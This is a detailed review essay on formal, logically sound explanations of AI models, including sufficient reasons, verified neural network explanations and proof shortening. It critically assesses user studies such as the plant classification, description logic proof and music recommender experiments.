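| neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP^PP-hard |

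The top right entry assumes that certain counting problems have no fast solution, as most researchers believe. The labels in the bottom row refer to problems at least as hard as the NP-hard ones and probably much harder. In a neural network, a program has to search through sets of features, and checking even one set is hard. Checking a probabilistic reason involves counting how many inputs change the output, which is harder still.

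For points models, the paper offers a way around the difficulty. A program adds features in order of contribution, as it would for a guaranteed reason, and estimates the probability by sampling until the estimate reaches the target. This is fast if the target can be very close to δ rather than exactly δ. According to the paper, a customer who asks for a 95% explanation would not care if the true figure were 94.9997%. That is easy to believe, but the paper does not address the harder question of whether customers understand what the 95% refers to.

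### Demanding more confidence

Some recent work strengthens the guarantee instead. Many models report a confidence with each output, and an ordinary sufficient reason guarantees the output but not the confidence. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, give an example from a census dataset. The model was 98% confident in its output for one person, and a minimal reason for that output had five conditions. Other people who met all five would get the same output, but the model's confidence could be as low as 51%. An explanation with six conditions guaranteed a confidence of at least 89%.

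Their program works like the deletion procedure, except that before dropping a condition it computes the lowest confidence that any matching input could have. It drops the condition only if that figure stays above a chosen threshold. They tested it on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small trees, and set the threshold at 25%, 50% or 75% of the score that the original input received. The table gives the average number of conditions and the average guaranteed confidence for inputs in the positive class:

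| Dataset | Ordinary reason | 25% threshold | 50% threshold | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (14 features) | 4.9 (58%) | 5.1 (71%) | 5.6 (79%) | 6.7 (84%) |
| MAGIC (10 features) | 3.5 (59%) | 4.0 (70%) | 4.4 (77%) | 5.3 (81%) |
| Mushroom (22 features) | 3.3 (62%) | 4.7 (91%) | 6.0 (97%) | 8.0 (99%) |
| Spambase (57 features) | 13.3 (52%) | 15.2 (71%) | 17.5 (83%) | 19.1 (89%) |

Chagas and colleagues describe the increase in length as modest. This is true at the lowest threshold, where explanations gained between 0.2 and 1.9 conditions. At the higher thresholds, the description depends on measuring the increase against all the features in the dataset. By that measure, the increase for the longest Spambase explanations was about 10%. But people read only the explanation, which became 44% longer. The mushroom explanations more than doubled in length.

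For between 1% and 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and the class, the program found an equally long explanation that guaranteed higher confidence. Since one output can have many minimal reasons of the same length, a program could sensibly use this guarantee to choose among them. Whether higher confidence justifies a longer explanation depends on the reader. An applicant refused a loan gains little from knowing that similar applicants would be refused confidently, but this kind of information might help a doctor a lot in deciding whether to order another test.

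### Neural networks

In image recognition each pixel is a feature, so explanations are much longer and each check is much slower. To find out whether a pixel can be left out, a program has to prove that the whole network's output would stay the same without it, and in the worst case the time for such a proof grows very quickly with the network's size. Recent methods make the task manageable partly by allowing each unlisted pixel to change only slightly, so their explanations don't guarantee the output for a completely different background.

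Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine several improvements to the deletion procedure. Their program first estimates how much a small change to each pixel could hurt the predicted class, and tries to free the least influential pixels first, which leads to smaller explanations. It also tests pixels in batches. If half the image can vary without changing the output, a single proof replaces hundreds, and if not, the program splits the batch and tries again. For networks of the type most often used for images, the averages changed as follows:

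| Images | Pixels, earlier method | Pixels, new method | Seconds, earlier method | Seconds, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits (MNIST) | 106 | 101 | 439 | 42 |
| traffic signs (GTSRB) | 569 | 356 | 1,898 | 251 |
| animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 665 | 554 | 1,617 | 371 |

The unlisted pixels could change by up to 5% for the digits and 1% for the other images.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that saves time by shrinking the network. It merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the error this could introduce, so the small network outputs ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs. Any set of pixels that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the check fails, the program looks for an input that changes the small network's output and tries it on the original.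 If the original's output does not change, the merging caused the failure, so the program splits some neurons again and repeats the check. This method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for digits and from about six and a half hours to under three for traffic signs. Given enough time, it finds the same explanation as the ordinary procedure. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, its explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the ordinary procedure.

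Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from two heuristic methods, Anchors and SIS, which look for sufficient sets by sampling. At most 25% of the explanations from either method were truly sufficient, and for CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% and 0%, so someone who reads such an explanation as a guarantee will usually be wrong. The comparison is a little harsh, since these methods aim for sets that are nearly sufficient. Anchors also took only about a second or less per image.

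The program highlights the 356 pixels on the image, so a lay user sees a shape rather than a list. Whether the shape makes sense may matter more than its size. For one 30 mph sign, the new method of Wu and colleagues reduced the explanation from 276 pixels to 117. By the researchers' own impression of this single image, the remaining pixels were concentrated on the "30", while the earlier ones were scattered over the background. They list usefulness to humans as something to evaluate in future. In the studies of constraints, ranges, probabilities, confidence and neural networks described here, researchers did not test any explanations on readers. They measured length, coverage, confidence and computing time, and assumed that shorter or more general explanations are easier to understand.

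Trimming a long explanation can also hide useful information, because its length can be a sign that the network is wrong. In one of Wu and colleagues' digit networks, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. They trained a simple classifier to spot errors from the explanation's size and the network's confidence, and it was right 82% of the time on a test set drawn from equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs.

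### Can a simpler explanation agree with the model everywhere?

With better algorithms, one might hope for an explanation that is short and also covers everything the model does. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that this is impossible in one precise sense. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs as the model f, a measure known as Kolmogorov complexity. Let g be an explanation, and c a constant that depends only on the programming language. The theorem is:

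*If K(g) < K(f) − c, then there is at least one input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x).*

If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

Rao's theorem depends on what counts as an explanation and what counts as simple. Rao treats an explanation as a complete substitute for the model, a function that gives an output for every input. The lender's letter about missed payments and high debt covers only applicants with both features, so it can be short and true. The theorem applies only if a reader turns the letter into a full rule, such as "the lender refuses people with both features and approves everyone else". That rule is simpler than the score sheet, but it is wrong about an applicant who has paid off the debt and still falls short of 60 points. Rao also shows that explanations limited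 to one region of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there.

Simplicity here also means the length of the shortest possible program, which can be much smaller than the model its developers built. The long decision tree that tested ten inputs one after another computes exactly the same function as the short rule "true if any input is yes." A large neural network might also have a shorter exact description, but no general method can determine the length of the shortest one. Rao equates this length with the mental effort needed to understand a function, but offers no evidence from readers, and a very short program can be extremely hard to follow.

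The theorem also doesn't show how much the simpler explanation gets wrong. It guarantees that the explanation disagrees with the model on at least one input, but the errors might be limited to inputs that never occur or might affect a large share of real applicants. That difference matters more than the existence of an error to someone deciding whether to rely on a simplified explanation of a lender's model.

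## Plant classification: does removing irrelevant details help people?

A group in Vienna and Bamberg ran experiments to test whether people understand simplified explanations better. Participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from computer-generated explanations, and some got explanations without the irrelevant details. The first experiment, which Saribatur, Langer and colleagues reported in *Towards Observing the Effect of Abstraction on Understandability of Explanations*, found no effect. The second, in 2026, found that some simplified explanations helped, but the evidence that removing details helps is weaker than the group's summary suggests.

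### Explanations from logical rules

The explanations came from answer set programming, a method of describing a problem as a list of logical rules. Each rule says that something holds whenever certain conditions hold. A user adds the facts of a case, and a program called a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit the rules and the facts, called answer sets. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) gives an example in which a manager sells any donkey older than ten unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the manager sells it. A 25-year-old donkey therefore has two answer sets, one in which the manager sells it and one in which it is a musician.

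The plant rules assigned a plant to a target class if it met certain conditions. The tool xclingo can show how the solver classified a plant, as a tree with the conclusion at the top and the supporting facts below. The tree is sound because it follows the actual rules, but it lists every positive condition of each rule it uses, including those that make no difference in any case the user is likely to meet.

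### Removing and clustering

There are two ways to simplify such a tree. *Removal* deletes a detail, while *clustering* merges several details into one, so that "water" and "mud" both become "water or mud". People also seem to simplify their explanations in a similar way. *Abstraction for Zooming-In to Unsolvability Reasons of Grid-Cell Problems* (2019) compared computer-generated abstractions with people's explanations of why certain grid puzzles had no solution, and found that people implicitly used abstraction.

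Suppose a flower belongs to the target class if it has leaves, has red petals and grows in wet ground, and that water and mud both count as wet ground. For a red flower with leaves that grows in water, the explanations would be:

| Version | The flower is in the class because... |
|---|---|
| full | it has leaves, it has red petals, and its ground is wet (water) |
| removal | it has red petals, and its ground is wet (water) |
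| clustering | it has leaves, it has red petals, and its ground is wet (water or mud) |
| both | it has red petals, and its ground is wet (water or mud) |

Clustering makes this explanation slightly longer but reduces the number of separate facts that the rules use, because one fact now replaces two.

Either change is acceptable only if the program's answers stay the same. Write P for the original rules, Q for the simplified rules, F for the facts of a case and AS for the answer sets. Let m be the translation into the simpler vocabulary, which here deletes "leaves" and replaces both "water" and "mud" with "water or mud". The condition is:

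*for every case F in the chosen set: m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(Q ∪ m(F)).*

On the left, the solver uses all the details, and the translation then simplifies the result. On the right, the translation simplifies the facts first, and the solver then applies the simplified rules. Both routes must give the same answers. For example, both place a red, leafy flower that grows in mud inside the class and a yellow one outside it.

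### Irrelevant in which cases?

The leaves are irrelevant only if every flower in the chosen set has them. If we add a leafless red flower that grows in water, the original rules exclude it but the simplified ones include it. A minimal sufficient reason in the standard sense must hold for every combination of values, so it would keep the leaves. The removal method can give a shorter explanation because that explanation only has to hold for the flowers in the chosen set.

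Saribatur, Knorr and colleagues required a much stronger guarantee in earlier work on these operations, *On Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Answer Set Programming*. The original and simplified programs must give matching answers no matter what facts a user adds. In their example of successful clustering, a trip to a conference, "took the plane" and "took the train" can become "used transport" because both lead to arrival and nothing else depends on which one was taken.

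This requirement often rules out simplifications that seem harmless. Knorr, Saribatur and Gonçalves (2026), in *Beyond Uniform*, describe a student who can take either a course on knowledge representation or a software seminar. The first is also an AI course, and a programmer might merge "knowledge representation course" and "AI course" into "core course". But if a user enters only "AI course" as a fact, the seminar remains possible, whereas entering the knowledge representation course settles the choice. After the merger both inputs become "core course", so no simplified program can give the right answers for both.

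Knorr and colleagues solve this by letting the programmer declare which facts can appear as input, such as the courses a student actually takes. They also show that removal is a special case of clustering, in which the translation replaces the removed detail with "true". Their relaxed guarantee still covers every combination of the declared inputs, so it would not allow a programmer to delete the leaves if leaves were a possible input. The plant experiment used an even weaker condition, that a detail be irrelevant relative to a set of cases.

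Somebody has to choose those cases. If a lender considered only applicants who live in the country, it could remove a residency condition from all its explanations without changing the answer for any of those applicants. An applicant from abroad could then not learn about the condition from the published explanations.

### Two experiments with plants

In the first experiment, 71 students of psychology or computer science decided whether plants were "dangerous", using a picture and a table of six attributes for each plant. Neither removal nor clustering had a significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.53 for the comparison of all four groups) or on confidence (p = 0.91).

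Saribatur and colleagues suspected two causes. Participants may have called doubtful plants dangerous to be safe, and the full explanations may already have been easy enough. For the second point they cite *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), which reports a study of people learning simple two-player games. Machine-learned rules helped people if they fell within a "cognitive window", the range in which people can use them. Rules outside it left people performing worse than those who had learned without help. Saribatur's group therefore planned to change the label and make the explanations more complex, but still possible to follow.

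For the 2026 experiment, the group recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each person saw one of the four versions of the explanations throughout. For each kind of plant, they studied two examples from the target class with explanations, then classified six new plants, which is a forward simulation test. The main results were:

| Measure | Comparison of all four groups | Significant differences between pairs |
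|---|---|---|
| accuracy | F = 2.72, p = 0.049 | clustering beat full (p = 0.009); both operations beat full (p = 0.016) |
| answer time | F = 6.41, p = 0.001 | both operations were faster than full (p = 0.018) and than clustering (p = 0.017) |
| confidence | F = 1.58, p = 0.19 | none |

F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if the version of the explanation made no difference.

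People were more accurate on plants that belonged to the class (82%) than on those that did not (70%), whichever explanation they had seen. The researchers point to older findings that people struggle with negative examples when membership requires several conditions at once.

### What removal did

The researchers conclude that clustering improves understanding and that removal reduces cognitive effort. Eiter and colleagues repeat this in their survey. But both significant differences in answer time involve the participants who got clustering and removal together. Participants who got removal alone were not significantly faster or more accurate than those who got the full explanation.

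The comparison between clustering and both operations is still evidence for removal, because those two groups' explanations differed only in the removed details. But it supports a narrower claim, that removing details from already clustered explanations helped people answer faster. The removal group's lack of a significant result is only weak evidence against an effect, because with 15 people in that group and 19 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. Comparing everyone who got removal with everyone who didn't would have tested removal more directly, and the researchers had analysed their first experiment that way.

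The faster answers may reflect less effort. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the fastest group was also more accurate than the full-explanation group. But in the first experiment, participants classified the new plants without the explanations in front of them. If the second experiment did the same, as seems likely, the times show only how quickly people applied a rule from memory.

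Removing irrelevant details left accuracy unchanged, which the researchers did not expect. They offer two possible reasons. The full explanations may already have been simple enough that shortening them brought no benefit. Or their definition of irrelevance may pick out what is distinctive rather than what is essential. They compare this to identifying a Siamese cat by its eye colour while ignoring its whiskers and paws, which all cats have. Participants may not have realised that the explanations left out shared features, which could have made it harder to apply what they had learned to new plants.

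Another, simpler reason is that if every flower has leaves, a person who checks for leaves loses a moment but still gets the right answer. A redundant condition of this kind can cause errors only indirectly, for instance by making people forget another condition. Removing it should therefore save time more than it prevents mistakes, and the results are at least consistent with that.

### Why clustering may have helped

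The researchers suggest that clusters gave participants a clearer structure for the rule. They don't think the effect came from a new concept, because the explanations gave only a list such as "water or mud" and never used the word "wet". Earlier research found that such lists do not necessarily bring the general concept to mind.

Alternatively, the clustered explanations may have helped simply because they contained more useful information. Someone who reads "water or mud" knows that a flower in mud also qualifies, but someone who reads only "water" can't tell unless the other example happens to show one. If so, clustering helped because it described more of the program's rule, which makes the explanation more complete, and the benefit had little to do with simplicity. A fair test would give another group the full explanation plus a sentence stating that mud counts too. If that group did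 as well as the clustering group, the extra information would account for the gain.

Clustering had the clearer effect on accuracy in this experiment, but most formal explanations only delete conditions until none is redundant, which resembles removal. Inflated explanations do something more like clustering, because they widen a condition to cover other values.

### How strong is the evidence?

The overall result for accuracy barely reaches the conventional threshold of 0.05. The p-values for the two pairs of groups match ordinary t-tests, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Four groups make six pairs, so the simplest correction multiplies each p-value by six, which gives about 0.054 for clustering and 0.096 for both operations. That correction is strict. A researcher who had planned only the three comparisons with the full explanation would multiply by three, and both results would stay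 below 0.05. The estimated benefit of clustering is large, about 0.9 standard deviations, but small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The results for answer time are more secure because the test used there already corrects for multiple comparisons and allows for unequal variance between groups.

The sizes of the groups are harder to explain. There were 19 people with full explanations, 19 with clustering, 15 with removal and 44 with both. The researchers attribute the imbalance to random assignment in real time. But if each group had had the same chance of gaining and keeping participants, a group as large as 44 would occur less than once in ten thousand experiments. Of the 157 people who started, 54 did not complete the survey, so perhaps more people dropped out of some groups than others. In that case, the people who remained might differ in patience or ability as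 well as in the explanations they saw. The researchers found no significant differences in age, gender or self-reported knowledge of computer science, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out. (The group sizes also add up to 97, although the reported sample is 99.)

Participants' impressions did not follow their performance. Neither their confidence nor their ratings of the explanations' usefulness differed significantly between the groups. The researchers interpret the similar ratings as a sign that all the explanations were useful, but the ratings can't show that without a group that had no explanations. Participants did have some sense of when they were right, as their average confidence was 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 69 for incorrect ones.

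One experiment found no benefit and a second found a modest one, mostly for explanations that included clustering. The experiments also provide little evidence about readers who meet a case outside the chosen set. Someone who learned the rule from the shorter explanation would wrongly put a leafless red flower in the class, while a reader of the full explanation would at least have seen that leaves were a condition.

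## Logical proofs: shorter versions tested on readers

The plant rules were simple, so even their full explanations were short. Other reasoning systems reach conclusions through long chains of steps, and several groups have shortened those chains and asked readers what they thought of them. Much of this work uses description logics, formal languages for stating how categories are related, for example that every cell is a compound. A collection of such statements is an ontology, and a program called a reasoner works out what follows from it.

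### Why there are no cell cultures

Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gave students an ontology with these five statements:

1. Every cell culture contains a cell and contains only cells.
2. Every cell culture is a material object.
3. Every material object contains an atom.
4. Every cell is a compound.
5. Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

Together they imply that there are no cell cultures. Any cell culture would contain an atom, and since it contains only cells, that atom would be a cell and therefore a compound, which the last statement rules out.

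The five statements form a *justification*, a minimal set of statements from which the conclusion follows. A justification is like a minimal sufficient reason, but it consists of statements in the ontology instead of features of a case. All five statements are needed, but half of the first is redundant, because the argument needs "contains only cells" but not "contains a cell". Some methods also trim individual statements.

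A *proof* adds the intermediate conclusions, such as "every cell culture contains an atom", each of which must follow from what came before. This makes a proof the fullest sound explanation a reasoning system can give for its conclusion. The reader can check every step and has to trust only the starting statements.

A proof need not describe what the program did, though. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) compares three sets of inference rules and finds that they can produce substantially different proofs of the same simple conclusion. The tool that Schiller, Schiller and Glimm describe in *Testing the Adequacy of Automated Explanations of EL Subsumptions* uses one program to find a justification and another to build a proof from it.

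### Shortening a proof without making it false

A program can merge neighbouring steps in a proof because each step only has to be valid. The long written proof about cell cultures has about 270 words and twice includes the tautology that anything that is an atom and a cell is an atom and a cell. The short version, at about 150 words, drops these tautologies and merges some steps. It also skips the step that reduced the first statement to "contains only cells", so it repeats the irrelevant half of that statement in the main argument.

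Merging every step leaves only the justification. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, warns that this can be too short. If all five statements seem reasonable, just listing them does not show where they clash.

A program can also hide steps that the reader already knows. *Evonne* (2022) describes a tool in which users can select familiar terms and collapse the part of a proof that supports any statement. Dropping background knowledge goes further, because the remaining statements are true but prove the conclusion only if the reader supplies what is missing.

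A program can introduce errors when it turns a shortened proof into English. Schiller's tool merged two steps that relied on a definition, but its wording turned the definition into a one-way statement. The text stated that a digestive system pathology is a condition located in part of the gastrointestinal tract, and concluded that a disease of the oesophagus is therefore a digestive system pathology. This is like concluding that an animal is a dog because every dog is an animal. One participant noticed the error, which made the published explanation invalid even though the underlying proof was valid.

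Finding the shortest proof can be hard, as can finding the shortest explanation of a decision tree. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020) shows that deciding whether a proof of a given size exists is NP-complete, but that the smallest tree-shaped proof is much easier to find.

### Leaving out rules and background facts

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested shortened explanations from Consensus, a system that uses ship-tracking data and written reports to detect events such as illegal fishing. They applied up to three simplification rules:

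- *Flatten Logic* removes restatements of facts and steps that merely join facts with "and".
- *Flatten Rules* removes the general rules that connect the facts to a conclusion.
- *Filter Knowledge* removes background facts.

The unshortened explanation of a blizzard warning stated each of four forecasts twice, then combined them two, three and four at a time. Flatten Logic reduced this to one sentence listing the four forecasts, followed by the conclusion and the rule that such conditions make a blizzard likely. Adding Flatten Rules left only the sentence with the forecasts.

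The researchers recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each participant saw six pairs of explanations, each a shorter and a longer version side by side, and rated both versions on five statements about understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trustworthiness. Five people with a defence background did the same for the maritime cases.

The online participants generally rated the more complex version higher, and in 10 of the 18 pairs the difference was significant on all five statements. (The tests pooled two scenarios for each comparison, so this amounts to five comparisons out of nine.) But the effect depended on what the shorter version left out, as these average ratings out of seven show:

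| Left out of the shorter version | Understanding, shorter / longer | Satisfaction, shorter / longer | Completeness, shorter / longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| repetition | 5.73 / 5.84 | 5.57 / 5.14 | 5.35 / 5.89 |
| background facts | 6.00 / 6.23 | 5.77 / 5.71 | 5.80 / 6.09 |
| general rules | 5.35 / 5.97 | 5.09 / 5.74 | 5.12 / 5.94 |
| general rules and background facts | 5.34 / 6.44 | 4.95 / 6.24 | 4.90 / 6.39 |

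In the last three rows, neither version contained the repetition. Participants clearly missed the general rules, which showed how the facts fitted together. Repetition was much less useful to them, and 65% said the unshortened version offered no additional helpful information. The paper reports no significant differences for that comparison, although its appendix gives p = 0.018 for both detail and completeness, in favour of the unshortened version.

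Some background facts were more useful than others. One explanation of a heatwave warning included the fact that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25, which participants called common sense. Filter Knowledge removed the forecast of high humidity from an asthma warning, but one participant said the humidity helped to explain the risk.

Everything the three rules removed had played a part in the system's reasoning, so the study mostly tests the effect of leaving out parts of that reasoning, rather than redundant conditions. Blom and colleagues intended readers to reach the same conclusion from the shortened version, but this did not always work. One fog warning kept the rule that fog forms in light winds and moist air after a clear night, but omitted the forecast of clear skies. A method that removed only redundant conditions would have kept that forecast.

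The study collected only ratings, and two of the five statements were about whether the explanation was detailed enough and complete, which favours longer text. The defence experts also tended to rate the longer versions higher, and they too disliked repetition. One expert valued the technical definition of illegal fishing, which "needn't involve any actual fish". Most of the experts used the rules to confirm what they already thought was obvious.

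### Preferences for short proofs

The experiment with the cell culture proof was the first of eight by a group in Dresden and Saarbrücken. In Study I, 16 students with basic knowledge of logic worked through four medical proofs, each either short or long and shown as either text or a tree of formulas. They rated the short proofs as easier in both formats. The short versions left out only trivial or easy steps and kept all the premises, so this study comes closer to testing redundancy than the Consensus study does.

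At the end, the students ranked the four versions from easiest (1) to hardest (4). The median rank was 1.5 for the short tree, 2 for both the short text and the long tree, and 3.5 for the long text. The long text was ranked significantly harder than both short versions, but the two trees did not differ significantly, so the students may have objected to long-winded prose more than to long proofs. One student preferred text because its redundancy "helps with connecting" the parts of an argument.

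Study II, with 101 people, showed that a short test of general reasoning predicted performance on logic tasks. The researchers used the test in Studies III and IV to compare readers of higher and lower ability. In Study III, 173 people ranked proofs shown as trees above proofs written as text, but the format made no detectable difference to their scores on questions about the proofs. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, which suggests that the questions were too hard to reveal much. Study IV used simpler proofs with 108 people, but the reasoning test no longer predicted their scores, so the researchers did not analyse the results further.

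*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) summarised these four studies as clearly showing a preference for shorter, tree-shaped proofs. Several experiments support the preference for trees, but only Study I compared short proofs with long ones. There is little other evidence about length. Seven computer scientists in Schiller's pilot study had mixed views on whether the explanations should be more concise. Ten regular users of description logics in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) disagreed about which proofs were easiest, though in some comparisons they favoured shorter ones with simpler steps.

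### Explaining why something does not follow

Studies V and VI were about conclusions that people might expect but the reasoner cannot draw. Suppose an ontology describes hunting films as showing a killing, and gives every film that shows violence an age rating of 16. The reasoner cannot conclude that hunting films get that rating, because no statement in the ontology classifies killing as violence.

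One way to explain this is to give a counterexample, a possible situation where all the statements are true but the expected conclusion is false. Another is abduction, which finds statements that would make the conclusion follow if added. For the hunting films, the program listed 14 such statements. They included "every killing is violence", but also "every dog is violence" and "everything friendly is a fight". Each would be enough by itself and contains nothing redundant, but most are absurd. As with the committee votes, removing redundancy within each explanation did not reduce the number of explanations.

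In Study V, 63 computer science students saw examples with a counterexample, with abduction or with no explanation, and then decided which of several similar statements followed. The groups averaged 21.5, 20.8 and 21.2 correct answers out of 24, with no significant difference (p = 0.73). These scores were so close to the maximum that even a helpful explanation could have raised them only slightly. The study also had fewer than the 158 participants the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a medium-sized effect.

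In Study VI, 18 regular users of an ontology editor did a more realistic task, repairing an ontology so that a missing conclusion would follow. In interviews, 16 preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 said the same of counterexamples. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, and six preferred the reverse. These users had a use for the explanations, unlike many of the students in Study V, who could evidently manage without them.

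### Do people skip what they already know?

Study VII tested whether people who know a subject need less detail, which is the assumption behind hiding known steps. It used two invented subjects, magical artefacts and science fiction, so that nobody had prior knowledge. Each participant read one proof about each subject. Before one of the two proofs, they watched a short video explaining the background to about half of its steps. The proofs started collapsed, and participants clicked to reveal as much as they wanted.

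Among 95 people, the video had no significant effect on clicks (p = 0.80), perceived difficulty (p = 0.22) or time (p = 0.60). They also scored about equally well on questions about the two proofs. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so a short video probably doesn't do much for the average reader of such proofs. But the study didn't compare a short proof with a long one, since everyone could open every step. A video about imaginary artefacts also doesn't give someone the kind of expertise that years of medical practice would.

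Study VIII repeated the task with seven people who knew some logic, and interviews with them revealed further problems. Some had followed the instruction to click only when necessary, while others had opened everything because they expected questions about the proof. Participants could also pass the questions by following the wording, without reading the proof. The researchers concluded that counting clicks had not worked as intended. The seven did tend to find the proof easier after the video, but the group was very small.

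The interviews also suggest why people might want to see steps they already know. Some participants opened the familiar parts because they doubted what the video had told them. The defence experts had used the Consensus rules in a similar way. Information that teaches readers nothing new can still let them check their understanding, so a program that hides known steps should probably keep them available.

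### Why the results conflict

Participants preferred longer explanations in the Consensus study and shorter ones in Study I, but the two studies cut different things. The shorter versions given to the students in Study I left out trivial steps, while those given to many Consensus participants left out rules that connected the facts. When the shorter Consensus versions left out only repetition, readers no longer clearly preferred the longer ones. The findings are therefore fairly compatible, since readers dislike repetition and obvious steps but want to know how the reasons lead to the conclusion.

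The readers also differed in their knowledge of logic. The students in Study I knew some, whereas about 61% of those in Study III had never worked with even its simplest form. An untrained reader may need a step that a trained reader finds obvious. Borgwardt's 2026 overview, *Explaining Description Logic Reasoning*, describes formal explanations as mainly useful for experts and lists explaining description logics to laypeople as future work.

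Preferences are also weak evidence of understanding, as the plant experiment suggested. The larger studies that measured performance compared formats, types of explanation or prior knowledge, and their tasks were often too easy or too hard. None established whether people understand a shortened proof better than the full one. Alrabbaa and colleagues proposed the more basic comparison of a full proof with the justification alone, and expected it to show a larger effect. None of the eight studies made that comparison, which would show directly whether a minimal set of reasons is enough for readers or they also need the intermediate steps.

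## A music recommender and a simulated AI: soundness and completeness tested separately

The studies of proofs varied how much an explanation contained, while nearly all of it stayed true. Two other studies deliberately made some explanations less true. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues varied both soundness and completeness in a music recommender, and they later turned their findings into advice for designers. A much larger experiment in 2026 varied only correctness.

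### How the recommender chose songs

The recommender used a year of listening records from about 200,000 users of the music website Last.fm. Each participant named five artists they would like on a playlist. The program then worked in two stages:

1. It found the 15 listeners whose tastes best matched those five artists, and picked the 20 other artists they played most.
2. It took the 25 most popular songs by each of those artists and had 100 decision trees vote on whether the participant would like each song. The trees had learned from songs that similar and dissimilar listeners played, using seven features such as tempo, loudness and danceability.

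The playlist consisted of the eight songs with the most certain votes. The 17 participants, none with a computing background, listened to it with printed explanations in front of them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it.

Everyone received a full list of the features the program could use. The other sheets differed between four groups:

| Group | People | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Program's confidence | Flowchart of the whole process |
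|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound and complete | 4 | sample of the 100 real trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| medium on both | 5 | one imitation tree | 10 | yes | no |
| sound, incomplete | 4 | sample of the 100 real trees | 5 | no | no |
| unsound, complete | 4 | one-feature rule | 15 | yes | yes |

To make the imitation tree, the researchers trained a single tree to reproduce the votes of the 100 trees. They made the one-feature rule in the same way, but allowed it only one test. The sheet might give a range for danceability and mark the other six features "Not used for this prediction", even though the real trees generally used several features. They compared this version to explanations from commercial services, such as a film service that justifies its choices by genre.

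### What participants understood

The group with the soundest and most complete explanations took three of the top four places for understanding, and the highest score overall was 8.4 out of 10. Most of the group with the medium version scored near the bottom, and people with sound but incomplete explanations were also among the lowest scorers. The researchers had expected the most detailed explanations to overwhelm people and the medium version to suit them best.

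On average, people in the two groups given the most complete explanations made more mentions of features the program used (5.5 against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer mentions of wrong ones (4.6 against 6.3). Adding the program's confidence to the explanations did not help, as only two people mentioned it, once each.

People who received the sound explanations, however, expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail 7.0 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for everyone else. Kulesza and colleagues treat this as a sign that the sheets were too complex. The uncertainty could also be partly a good thing, since someone who sees several different trees for one song has reason to doubt that they understand the whole system.

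People lost trust in the least sound explanations. The three lowest trust ratings all came from the group with the one-feature rule, where one participant couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. But participants did not distinguish well between untrue and incomplete explanations. The one-feature group also rated its explanations as incomplete, although they were among the most complete in the study. Even so, this group rated the benefits of the explanations relative to the effort most favourably.

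Participants still misunderstood what information the system used, even with a complete explanation. Every one of them assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice. People can draw false conclusions from what a short explanation omits, but these participants all had the full list of features. One had read it several times and still asked whether the program took account of the lyrics. Even in the best-informed group, one person explained a recommendation by loudness alone.

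### How far to trust the 2013 results

Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. They described the study as qualitative, and with only four or five people per group, this conclusion is only tentative. If the explanations made no difference, any particular group of four would still take at least three of the top four places about 2% of the time, and some group would do so about 12% of the time. The 12% figure is the fairer one because the researchers had expected a different group to win.

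The design also makes it hard to separate the two properties. To judge soundness, the researchers compared the two groups that saw real trees with the others, and found that fewer people with sound explanations understood how the program chose artists. But half of the people with sound explanations had no flowchart and saw only five similar listeners, so they had less information about how the program did this. The researchers also suggest that the complicated tree sheets drew attention away from the flowchart, because people with sound explanations looked at it 0.8 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for people with the one-feature rule. If the lower average includes the four people who never received a flowchart, those who had one looked at it about 1.6 times.

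Only two comparisons change either soundness or completeness while holding the other fixed. More complete explanations were associated with better understanding among people with sound explanations, as were sounder explanations among people with complete ones. People with unsound but complete explanations had the second-highest average score, well ahead of most people with sound but incomplete ones. This is the best evidence that completeness matters more, but the comparison involves eight people.

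Participants lost points for describing the program as following a single path through a tree, which is what a careful reader of the imitation tree would conclude. Some participants in the medium group may therefore have scored low because they correctly understood a false explanation.

The sounder explanations were also more complex, which is the most important problem for judging formal explanations from this study. The sound sheet showed several trees, each with ranges for up to seven features, while the least sound sheet gave one range for one feature, so nobody received a short, true explanation of a song. Such an explanation is possible, since the researchers who widened exact values into ranges computed minimal reasons for forests of 100 trees. For a song, it might give a range of loudness and a range of danceability that together guarantee a majority of the votes. It would be sound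 and incomplete, like the explanations that did badly in 2013, but much easier to read.

Miller repeats the study's conclusion about completeness but wrongly says the researchers trained the recommender to give less correct recommendations. The recommender worked the same way for everyone, and only the explanations changed.

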